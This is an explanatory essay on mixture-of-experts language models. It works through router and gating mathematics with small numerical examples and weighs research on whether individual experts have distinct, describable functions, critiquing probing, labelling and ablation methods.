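# Are the experts in a mixture-of-experts model real functional units?

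## What does a mixture-of-experts layer compute?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that predicts text while running only a small part of itself on each word. Most of its layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to run. This design is now the usual one for large models. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all MoE models.

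The word "expert" suggests a division of labour, with one expert for chemistry, say, and another for French. Researchers disagree on whether trained models divide the work anything like this. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a single expert usually has a job that can be described in a sentence, which would make it a good unit for analysing the model. Ye and colleagues argue that single experts respond to unrelated things, and that the meaningful unit is the sequence of experts that a word passes through. A third possibility is that the choice of expert mostly marks where a computation ran, while the computation belongs to the model as a whole. To judge between these views, we need to know what the layer does, and explaining that takes only a little mathematics.

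### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (151,669 entries for the models in Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025)). It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state, written *h* below. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry, and these scores are its prediction of the next token.

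A layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of these models, makes two additions. Attention comes first. It moves information between positions, by comparing the current token with earlier ones and copying in a weighted mixture of what they hold. This is how the hidden state at the word "bank" comes to differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The feed-forward network comes second and acts on one position at a time, with no access to the others. Herbst and colleagues write the whole step as a sum:

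*r*(next layer) = *r*(this layer) + Δ*r*(attention) + Δ*r*(feed-forward)

In a dense model, one feed-forward network uses all its weights to process every token. An MoE layer replaces that network and leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged.

### The router and the experts

An MoE layer has *N* experts, *E*₁ to *E*ₙ, each a feed-forward network with its own weights. A typical expert multiplies *h* by two matrices, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one result, multiplies the output entry by entry with the other result, and maps the product back to the size of *h* with a third matrix. The entries of that intermediate product are the expert's neurons. For each token, the layer does the following.

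1. The router computes one score per expert, *s* = *Rh*. Here *R* is a matrix with one row for each expert, so an expert's score measures how far *h* points along that expert's row.
2. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores. These are the expert set for that token.
3. It turns their scores into gate weights *g*ᵢ, usually with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total.
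4. It runs the selected experts and adds up their outputs, *y* = Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*), with *g*ᵢ = 0 for every expert outside the set. The vector *y* goes into the residual stream.

Models differ in the third step. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a softmax over only the selected experts, so the gate weights add up to one. Other models take the softmax over all experts before dropping most of them, or use a different function. All of these variants use hard routing, in which only a few experts run.

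Under soft routing, by contrast, every expert would have a gate weight above zero for every token. The output would then vary smoothly with the scores, but the model would have to run all its experts on every token.

### A worked example

This example uses a hidden state with two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and a layer with four experts and *k* = 2. The router's rows and the experts' outputs below are invented. Experts 3 and 4 don't run, so their entries in the last column show what they would output if they did.

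| Expert | Row of *R* | Score | Gate weight | Output *E*ᵢ(*h*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (2, −4) | 0 | 0 | (−3, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (2, 2) |

Experts 1 and 2 have the top two scores. A softmax over all four scores gives them 0.64 and 0.24, and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.73 and 0.27. A softmax over the two scores alone gives the same result. The output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54), which changes the residual stream from (2, 1) to (2.73, 1.54). Soft routing would have kept all four gate weights, 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and produced (0.45, 0.63).

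Now suppose the hidden state is (2.49, 1). The scores are 2.49, 1, 0.98 and −1.49, so experts 1 and 2 still run, with gate weights 0.82 and 0.18. If the first number rises to 2.51, the scores become 2.51, 1, 1.02 and −1.51, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. The gate weights are still 0.82 and 0.18, but the second now multiplies expert 3's output. With the expert outputs in the table, this change of less than one per cent in the hidden state makes *y* jump from (0.82, 0.37) to (0.26, 0.18).

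So two tokens with nearly identical hidden states can go to different experts, and a list of the selected experts doesn't show how close the router scores were. How much the switch changes the output depends on how different the experts are. If experts 2 and 3 had learned almost the same function, the output would barely have changed.

### What follows from the formulas

In the first calculation, experts 3 and 4 contributed exactly zero. The layer never ran them, so nothing in their weights could have affected that token at that layer. Dense networks have no such clean boundary, which is a large part of why experts are appealing as units of analysis. We can infer much less from an expert being selected. Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert can still output a vector near zero, so they measure an expert's activity by the length of what it adds to the residual stream, *g*ᵢ‖*E*ᵢ(*h*)‖,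 and not by its gate weight alone.

The router's only input is the hidden state *h*, so it can route the two senses of "bank" differently only if attention and earlier layers have already encoded the difference in *h*. The router also uses only part of *h*. It computes each expert's score as a linear function of *h*, using one row of *R* per expert, so in a model with 128 experts per layer and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the scores depend on at most 128 independent directions. A change in *h* at right angles to all of these doesn't affect which experts run at that layer, though the experts that run still receive it.

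At least one prominent model family, DeepSeek-V4, is an exception. Its first three MoE layers use hash routing, in which a predefined function of the token's identity determines the experts, regardless of context (DeepSeek, 2026). A table of which tokens reach which expert in those layers would show perfect regularity, but only because the developers fixed the assignments before training.

Expert numbers are arbitrary labels. Swapping experts 2 and 3 in the example, along with the matching rows of *R*, doesn't change the function the layer computes. Nothing in the architecture connects expert 17 in one layer with expert 17 in the next, since they have separate weights and separate routers select them. When Ye and colleagues drew the routes of tokens through a model with the experts in their default order, even coherent routes looked tangled, and they had to reorder the experts at each layer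 to make any pattern visible.

### Load balancing and shared experts

If the router happens to favour an expert early in training, that expert trains on more tokens and improves, so the router sends it still more, while the other experts learn little. Uneven traffic also wastes hardware, because developers spread the experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Developers therefore add load balancing, which pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts.

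The standard way to balance load across experts is to add a penalty to the training objective, which *Function Over Form* (2026) gives as Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i* and *p*ᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. With four experts and one active per token, an even split gives a penalty of 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.25. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 1. Another method adds an adjustable bias to each expert's score, then lowers it for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones during training. DeepSeek-V4 combines this with a slight penalty on imbalance within a single sequence.

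Some of the router's choices reflect a quota as well as the content of the hidden state. The amount of text the quota covers also matters, and Qwen Team balances over a large global batch specifically to encourage specialisation.

Some models add shared experts, which run on every token alongside the selected ones. Routing statistics don't cover shared experts because the router doesn't select them, although they may contribute much of the layer's output. DeepSeek keeps one in each MoE layer of its V4 models, but Qwen Team dropped them from Qwen3. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that adding one slowed inference without measurably improving quality.

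### Why developers use MoE layers

A model with more parameters can generally store and do more, but in a dense model every extra parameter adds computation on every token. An MoE layer avoids this by running only a fixed number of experts, *k*, on each token, so adding experts enlarges the model but leaves the computation per token almost unchanged.

OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, 19.1 billion of them in the MoE layers. Each token uses 4 of 32 experts, or about 2.4 billion of the MoE parameters. Attention and the final conversion to vocabulary scores each use another 0.6 billion, for a total of 3.6 billion active parameters. Qwen Team reports that its MoE base models perform about as well as its dense base models trained on the same data, with a fifth of the active parameters.

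Interpretability was not the aim of the design, as Herbst and colleagues also note, so if experts turn out to be intelligible units, that is a by-product. The *Mellum2 Technical Report*, for example, describes a choice between 2 and 8 active experts. Using 2 cut the response time by a factor of about 1.5 but made the model substantially worse, so the developers chose 8 as the best trade-off between quality and speed.

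Most of the evidence on this question comes from a few open models small enough for academic researchers to study in detail. The table lists four of them, along with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the large open models of 2026, to show the difference in scale. The figures for OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite come from Ye and colleagues, and the rest come from the developers' reports.

| Model | MoE layers | Experts per layer | Active per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active |
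| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30B / 3B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 20.9B / 3.6B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 7B / 1B |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 64 | 6 | yes | 16B / 2B |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6T / 49B |

Even the small models have many possible expert sets at each layer. gpt-oss-20b routes each token to 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 sets, and Qwen3-30B-A3B routes each token to 8 of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion. The number of possible sequences of sets across layers is far larger.

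The largest recent models also depart from the simple picture in how they carry information between layers. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream to four parallel vectors and mixes them between layers. Kimi (2026) describes K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that activates 16 of 896 experts. Its layers retrieve selected earlier representations, whereas an ordinary transformer keeps only a running sum. Results from the four smaller models may well apply to these larger ones, but the models differ in architecture as well as size.

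### Terms from interpretability research

Superposition means that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The network gives each concept its own direction in the hidden state, and these directions are nearly at right angles, so concepts interfere only a little as long as few are present at once.

A neuron in such a network tends to be polysemantic, meaning it is active for several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic neuron is active for only one. Researchers also apply these terms to whole experts, and much of the dispute between Herbst et al. and Ye et al. is about which term fits.

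A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and many features are each active for one recognisable concept, such as legal citations. Training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of computing power, so Herbst and colleagues hope that experts, which are already part of the model, could do part of the same job.

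Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. There are two ways to ablate an expert, and they can give different results. In the worked example, setting expert 2's output to zero without replacing it changes *y* from (0.73, 0.54) to (0.73, 0). Barring expert 2 from selection lets expert 3 take its place, with gate weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and *y* becomes (0.52, 0.12). The first method measures the effect of losing expert 2's output, while the second also measures how well expert 3 compensates.

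## What would make an expert a functional unit?

The output of an MoE layer is exactly Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*), the gated sum of its selected experts' outputs. In that sense the division into experts is faithful for every token, and neither Herbst and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues would dispute that. They disagree about whether each expert has its own function, which the formula doesn't settle.

### Why an exact sum proves little

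One advantage of treating experts as units is that they are the model's own parts, so they carry no approximation error. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the hidden states it rebuilds, and the error can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how neural networks work inside, cites an experiment that replaced hidden states in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Even with 16 million features in the autoencoder, the altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

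But exact sums are easy to get. If the 12,800 neurons of a dense feed-forward network are split at random into 128 groups of 100, the network's output is exactly the sum of the groups' contributions, yet nobody would expect a random group to have a particular function. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, make a similar point about single neurons. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is far too long and its parts are polysemantic. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue more generally that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since we have its weights and can do the arithmetic, but that this doesn't amount to understanding it.

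We should ask for more than exactness. Braun and colleagues propose a method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, that splits a network's weights into components and trains them to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful components add up to the original weights. Components are minimal if as few as possible are needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input. The method measures a component's simplicity by how many independent directions it uses and over how many layers.

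Experts meet these criteria unevenly. They are automatically faithful, since each expert weight belongs to exactly one expert. They are sparse, but not minimal in the intended sense, because the developers fix *k* in advance. For example, gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per layer on every token, whether it is a comma or part of the hardest step of a proof. Simplicity is the hardest criterion for experts to meet. The 19.1 billion MoE parameters of gpt-oss-20b are divided among 768 experts, or about 25 million each, which is enough for many mechanisms. A mechanism may also extend over several layers, as Braun and colleagues point out, while an expert usually sits in one. They tested their method only on toy networks with known mechanisms, so I would treat the criteria as a good definition of the goal but not yet as a procedure for large models.

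Sharkey and colleagues doubt that networks divide naturally along architectural lines. Researchers have found both single neurons and attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, to be polysemantic, and whole layers seem too coarse. The review doesn't include experts in this list, but in a separate passage on models built to be easier to take apart, they suggest that experts may become individually interpretable if there are enough of them and few enough run at once. They add that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have reduced performance and still let superposition "sneak through".

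### Two experts that cancel

A small invented case shows how an exact sum can mislead. Suppose that on some kind of token a layer always selects experts A and B together, each with a gate weight of 0.5. A outputs *u* + *v* and B outputs *u* − *v*, where *u* and *v* are vectors. The layer's output is

*y* = 0.5(*u* + *v*) + 0.5(*u* − *v*) = *u*

The sum is exact, and *v* does nothing.

Let *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 3). A outputs (1, 3), B outputs (1, −3), and the layer weights each by 1/2, so it adds (1, 0) to the residual stream. Suppose the second coordinate encodes whether the text is French. Anyone who studied A alone would call it a French expert, and anyone who studied B alone would say it suppresses French. Both descriptions are accurate about the experts' outputs, but the layer leaves the French coordinate unchanged. Measuring activity by the length of an expert's contribution doesn't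 help either, since A and B each contribute a vector of length 1.58 and the total has length 1.

Braun and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to a network's weights from faithfulness to its behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the example, we could replace *v* with any other vector without changing a single prediction, so a description of A that mentions *v* is true of the weights but irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

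Removing B should reveal this, but the result depends on how the experimenter removes it. In the last row of the table, a third expert, C, takes B's place with a gate weight of 0.5 and outputs *w*.

| Way of removing B | Layer output | In numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set B's output to zero | (*u* + *v*)/2 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Set it to zero and rescale A's gate weight to 1 | *u* + *v* | (1, 3) |
| Bar B from selection, so that C runs | (*u* + *v* + *w*)/2 | (1, 0) if C is a copy of B |

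With rescaling, the error is exactly *v*, the part that did nothing in the intact model. The larger *v* is, the more important B looks. If *v* is zero, so that A and B are duplicates, removing B with rescaling has no effect, but removing it without rescaling halves the output. Even when *v* is large, barring B may have no effect if C happens to do what B did. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) bar experts in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, a pre-registered test of whether groups of experts form separate modules. They set the router's scores for the barred experts to minus infinity before it picks the top *k*.

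A real model is unlikely to keep such a perfect balance. With gate weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the output would be *u* + 0.2*v*, so some of *v* would remain. But partial cancellation only requires two experts that often run together and whose outputs point partly in opposite directions.

### What it means to have a job

To say that an expert handles French is to say that a simple account of the model is true of the complicated one. Geiger and colleagues give this idea an exact form, which they call causal abstraction. It starts from two models, a low-level one (the network with all its activations) and a high-level one (a short algorithm with a few variables). An alignment matches each variable in the algorithm with a group of activations in the network and sets the remaining activations aside. Write τ for the translation from network states to algorithm states, and ω for the translation from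 interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the alignment covers,

τ(the network after *i*) = the algorithm after ω(*i*)

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a small hand-built network that looks at two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. To test whether the network follows this algorithm, we can run it on triangle, triangle, square, pentagon. Only the first pair matches, so the output is False. We then overwrite the activations of the neurons thought to hold the first answer with the values they have on an input whose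 first pair doesn't match. If the network follows the algorithm, the output should change to True, because it now treats neither pair as matching. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by the proportion of swaps whose outcome it predicts correctly.

The same check applies to experts. If expert A marks text as French, copying its contribution from a French passage into the same layer while the model processes an English passage should make French words more likely. If it doesn't, the description is wrong, however well it fits the passages on which A runs. Geiger and colleagues regard any division of a network into parts as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. They also hold that an explanation can be more or less faithful to the network, and that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the explanation's purpose.

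### Five tests for an expert

The criteria above, and the ways an expert can meet some but not others, suggest five tests. An expert can pass each test to a greater or lesser extent.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | One short phrase predicts, on new text, which tokens the expert is active on | Its use takes a list of unrelated cases to describe |
| Removal | Removing it harms the described job more than removing a matched control does | Removing comparable experts does as much harm |
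| Replacement | The job still suffers when another expert runs in its place | Another expert does about as well |
| Company | Its output has the same effect whichever experts run beside it | The effect vanishes or reverses with different companions |
| Context | It has the same role in new subjects, formats and sources of text | It does one thing in prose and another in code |

A description of an expert can easily pass the description test even if it is too narrow or too broad. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy, a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson makes it peck would be misleading, because scarlet would have worked just as well. Similarly, an expert that seems to handle chemistry might respond to any long technical noun, and testing it only on chemistry texts would not reveal this. The description has to remain accurate when the expert is also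 tested on similar material, such as medical and legal terms. It also has to cover more than when the expert is selected. Sharkey and colleagues say that a description of a component can cover what makes it active or what happens as a result, and preferably both. An expert that is used in a consistent pattern but has no distinctive effect would be a routing artefact, meaning that the pattern in the router's choices doesn't reflect a division of work among the experts.

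The removal test needs a matched control because removing almost any working part of a network does some harm. Suppose removing a supposed chemistry expert lowers a model's chemistry score from 70 to 64. That expert is special if removing others in the same layer, with similar traffic and gate weights, lowers the score by only 0 or 1 point, but not if it lowers the score by 5 to 7. Salomone and colleagues remove groups of 16 experts and compare the harm with that from removing random groups of 16. They require the harm to exceed the random average by two standard deviations, and the harm to every other ability to be at most a third of the harm to the ability being tested. The random groups match the number of experts but not their traffic. A group chosen because it often handles some kind of text will process more of that text than a random group, so part of any difference could come from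 disturbing more tokens.

An expert that fails the replacement test can still have a function, just as a kidney does even though people can live with only one. If three experts can each do the same job, the job belongs to all three, and it is wrong to assign it to just one. Removal and replacement therefore need separate experiments, one that sets the expert's output to zero and one that lets another expert run in its place.

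Expert A in the cancelling pair fails the company test because its *v* survives only when B doesn't run. The test corresponds to a requirement in causal abstraction that a high-level account may leave out variables only if the effects it describes are stable when those variables change. The other *k* − 1 selected experts are the most obvious variables that a one-expert description leaves out. In gpt-oss-20b, an expert could run beside any of 4,495 combinations of three others, so experimenters can only test a sample of them.

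The company test changes the other experts while keeping the text fixed, and the context test changes the text. In ordinary use, the text and the other experts change together, because the router pairs a given expert with different ones for prose and for code. An expert that appears to change its role between prose and code may therefore be doing the same thing alongside different experts. Checking whether its role really changes requires forcing the same other experts to run on both kinds of text.

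### The argument that experts divide the work

The case for experts as functional units goes as follows.

1. An unselected expert contributes nothing to the layer's output for that token. (Architecture)
2. Each expert has its own weights. (Architecture)
3. Training rewards useful assignments of tokens to experts. (Empirical)
4. So the identity of the selected experts marks a division of function.

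The first two premises are true of any MoE layer with hard routing, even one with 32 identical experts. They show only that experts *can* do different things, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third premise.

Training adjusts the router to reduce prediction errors, but this may not give each expert a single job. Braun and colleagues, citing an earlier review, say that each expert tends to specialise in the part of the data it sees. That part could still be a mixture of unrelated things. Training also never compares all the experts on a token, because an expert that doesn't run produces no output. The training calculation therefore contains no information about whether that expert would have done better.

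Load balancing is a further complication, because it pushes a model to split common jobs across experts and combine rare ones within an expert. Suppose a layer has 32 experts that receive exactly equal traffic, and a quarter of all tokens are code. Code then takes up the capacity of eight experts, so no single expert can handle all of it. A job that arises on one token in a thousand can't fill an expert, so any expert that does it must also do other work. Real balancing is looser than this, but it pushes in the same direction.

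### The argument that experts only mark a location

The opposing case also has two architectural premises and an empirical one.

1. The router and the experts read a hidden state that attention and earlier layers have built. (Architecture)
2. The layer adds the experts' outputs together, and later layers read the running total. (Architecture)
3. Many different expert sets give similar results. (Empirical)
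4. So the identity of the selected experts marks where the computation ran, and not what the model computed.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because every part of every system works on inputs that come from elsewhere. A liver is still an organ even though its blood comes from the heart. The premise does rule out crediting an expert with recognising something that the hidden state already encoded, such as which sense of "bank" is meant. An expert that the router selects for French text might do something specific to French, or something it would do on any text.

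The second premise makes cancellation possible, as with A and B. It doesn't show that trained experts cancel to any great extent.

The third premise is a claim about functional redundancy, and there is some direct evidence for it. Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of the most widely shared experts in Command A+, a Cohere model with 128 experts per layer and 8 active. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell by only about 0.11, with no sudden collapse, so other experts evidently took over much of the work. But the sample had just 80 questions, so a drop of 0.11 is about nine answers, and experts that serve many kinds of text may be easier to replace than specialised ones. As with kidneys, the premise would only partly support the conclusion even if it held everywhere, because interchangeable experts can still divide the work between groups.

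The two arguments agree about the architecture, but each needs a strong form of its empirical premise to be true. The remaining question can be framed as whether an MoE model is nearly decomposable into experts. In the study of complex systems, a system is nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. The standard example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat evens out within a room in hours and between rooms in days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

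Experts within a single layer are even more separate than the rooms. No neuron in one expert connects to a neuron in another, and experts affect each other only by competing for the *k* places and for shares of the gate weight. The comparison is weaker across layers. Later layers read only the sum of the experts' outputs, which resembles an overall temperature, but the sum is a vector of thousands of numbers, and a later expert may respond to any detail in it. Experimenters can measure how much of that detail matters by changing one expert's output in an early layer and recording how much the selection and outputs of later experts change.

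## Can one description cover what an expert does?

In 2024, three teams that released open MoE models looked at which experts ran on which text, and they came to different conclusions. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of the eight experts in a layer of Mixtral ran on text from different sources. They were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic. In all three layers they checked, the router used the experts in nearly the same proportions for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they did find were more superficial. In code, for example, the router always sent indentation to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers.

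*OpenMoE* (2024) reports that routing in a model with 32 experts depended mainly on the token itself. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended. One expert's top tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". A third expert appeared to specialise in mathematics and code only because it handled "=" and line breaks, which are common there. The model was weak, scoring 26% on a four-option exam, which is close to chance. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral.

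*OLMoE* (2024) measures domain and vocabulary specialisation separately, and Herbst and colleagues cite it for the view that experts specialise in broad domains.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences between early and deep layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) finds that token identity dominates routing in the first layers, while routing in the middle layers clearly depends on context. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tried to predict which experts would run in gpt-oss-20b from the token alone. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of "active" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of active cases found). The score was 0.47 at layer 4 and between 0.30 and 0.44 at the deeper layers they tested.

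Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral count on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. A few experts ran far more often on ArXiv papers or GitHub code, but for most experts, each source's share of the tokens they processed was close to its share of the whole collection. This is evidence against experts specializing in topics, but it is little help in judging whether experts have grammatical or structural jobs, since an expert that handled the word "and" would also run on every kind of text.

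### The case for narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do have specific functions, which are narrower than handling "mathematics" but less superficial than handling the token *ed*. A typical function, they say, is closing brackets in LaTeX, the markup language scientists use to write formulas. Their argument starts with the neurons inside each expert.

The study used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons it takes to detect a concept, such as whether a token is part of a superscript. For each concept, it collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples, and picked the *k* neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples. It then trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone, using three quarters of the tokens, and tested it on the rest. If the classifier does well with *k* = 1, that neuron is close to a detector for the concept.

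Herbst and colleagues did this for 58 concepts in six MoE models and six dense ones, with *k* from 1 to 64. The concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, code and simple properties of text such as capital letters. The MoE models did better on almost every concept, and the gap was widest at *k* = 1. OLMoE-1B-7B beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

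This comparison favours MoE models in two ways. First, Herbst and colleagues report the best result from each model, which comes from the best layer of a dense model but from the best expert in any layer of an MoE model.

| Model | Type | Candidates for "best" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | dense | 32 layers |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | dense | 36 layers |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MoE | 256 experts |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | MoE | 1,024 experts |
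| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 6,144 experts |

The best of 6,144 attempts will usually beat the best of 36, even if no single expert is cleaner than a dense layer. The same problem affects the finding that models which activate a smaller fraction of their experts have cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates the largest fraction, scored noticeably lower than sparser models like Qwen3-30B-A3B, but it also had by far the fewest candidates.

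The other advantage comes from the choice of test tokens. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they describe balancing the sample before this filter. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are superscripts, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. The filter would also leave an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B with about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, fewer than 80 of them in the test set, so some of the 6,144 experts will score well by luck. A fairer comparison would split each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as there are experts in a layer, and rebalance the tokens after filtering.

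Even if the result survives that, it only concerns individual neurons. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 of them, and if each detected a different concept, the expert could have about a thousand different functions. Herbst and colleagues argue that these functions should be related, because the router sends each expert a related family of tokens. To check this, they had to describe whole experts.

### Labels from the strongest examples

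The labelling procedure has three steps.

1. Herbst and colleagues ran each model on 2 million tokens of varied text, cut into snippets of 32 tokens. They ranked the snippets for each expert by its largest contribution to the residual stream, *g*ᵢ‖*E*ᵢ(*h*)‖, and kept the top 40.
2. They gave 20 of these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with the tokens that the expert's output most favoured as the next word. The language model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.
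3. They gave the label to the same language model in a separate role as scorer, with 10 more of the top 40 snippets and 10 snippets on which other experts in the layer were active. The scorer judged which snippets fitted the label.

They applied this to every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 scored above 0.9.

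Some labels are very specific. One expert in ERNIE marks the "v" between the parties in the name of a court case. Other labels could apply to much of their layer. In layer 4 of ERNIE, expert 38's label is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and expert 32's label is almost the same but adds URLs. A few labels list unrelated things. Expert 6 in layer 15, for example, handles the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions.

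Herbst and colleagues also publish failures. One OLMoE expert received a label about completing abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of its 20 snippets, but the expert also helped to complete "jungle", "Answers" and web addresses. The scorer accepted only the abbreviations, so precision was perfect but recall was 0.3, for an F1 of 0.46.

### The trigger-target test

A label that fits existing snippets might still fail on new text, so Herbst and colleagues tested the labels on new prompts. They picked ten random experts in each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, had the language model write 20 prompts per expert based on its label, and checked the prompts by hand. Each prompt had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. For an expert labelled as handling role-playing games, one prompt was "To calculate the melee damage,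 add your Strength", with "modifier" as the target.

They then ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution. This method calculates how much the vector that an expert adds to the residual stream would contribute to the target word's score if it went straight to the end of the model. In most cases the labelled expert came first or at least in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time.

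Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts per token, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight, and we learn much about an expert's effect only when it ranks first. An average expert is absent from 87.5% of tokens, so absence from 80% of the control prompts is unremarkable. The test does establish that the labels predict routing, because the router consistently selected these experts on the matched prompts, whereas chance would select each one an eighth of the time. But prompts written from a label can't show what else the expert responds to.

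Direct logit attribution also isn't an intervention, because it changes nothing in the model, although Herbst and colleagues call their evidence causal. For an expert in layer 4 of OLMoE, the calculation ignores what the 11 later layers do with its output, which might include cancelling it. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking labels with ablations.

### Two examples of task experts

The clearest case is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE. It activates within LaTeX formulas and makes closing braces more likely, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Expert 59 in layer 14 appears to complete text with vocabulary from role-playing games. After text about combat, it makes words such as "raid", "spell" and "experience" more likely, and its label scored 0.82.

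Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without labels. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar words and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the layer's average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They did this for the tokens the expert receives and for the tokens its output favours.

| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Favoured, 10 clusters | Favoured, 5,000 clusters |
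| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |

They read the high scores in the last column as a sign of a narrow task. Part of the rise from 10 to 5,000 clusters is mathematically inevitable, because dividing categories more finely can't make two distributions more alike. The low score at 10 clusters is better evidence of a narrow task, since an expert for a broad domain should already score high there.

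The low scores for received tokens are harder to fit with the labels. Both experts receive close to the ordinary mix of tokens for their layer, and most of the tokens that reach the role-playing expert are words like "and", "of" and "into". Some of those will come from texts about games, which a count of tokens doesn't show. But an average OLMoE expert runs on an eighth of all tokens, and texts about games make up far less than an eighth of all text. Even if this expert received only a tenth as many tokens as average, it would run on more than 1% of all tokens, so most of the tokens it processes almost certainly come from texts about other things.

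### Many small domains in one expert

Lasy and colleagues study this other activity. Text contains far more fine-grained categories, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles related micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, which all belong to medicine. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which they favour, it handles unrelated ones.

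They give two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated kinds of text. The first extends superposition from neurons to experts. Kinds of text that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, while related kinds would often need the same neurons at once.

The other reason is load balancing. A small training batch may cover only a few topics, and if the router has to spread the batch over all the experts, it must split those topics among them. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens and probably cover most broad topics, so this reason seems weaker for OLMoE unless balancing acts on smaller portions of the batch.

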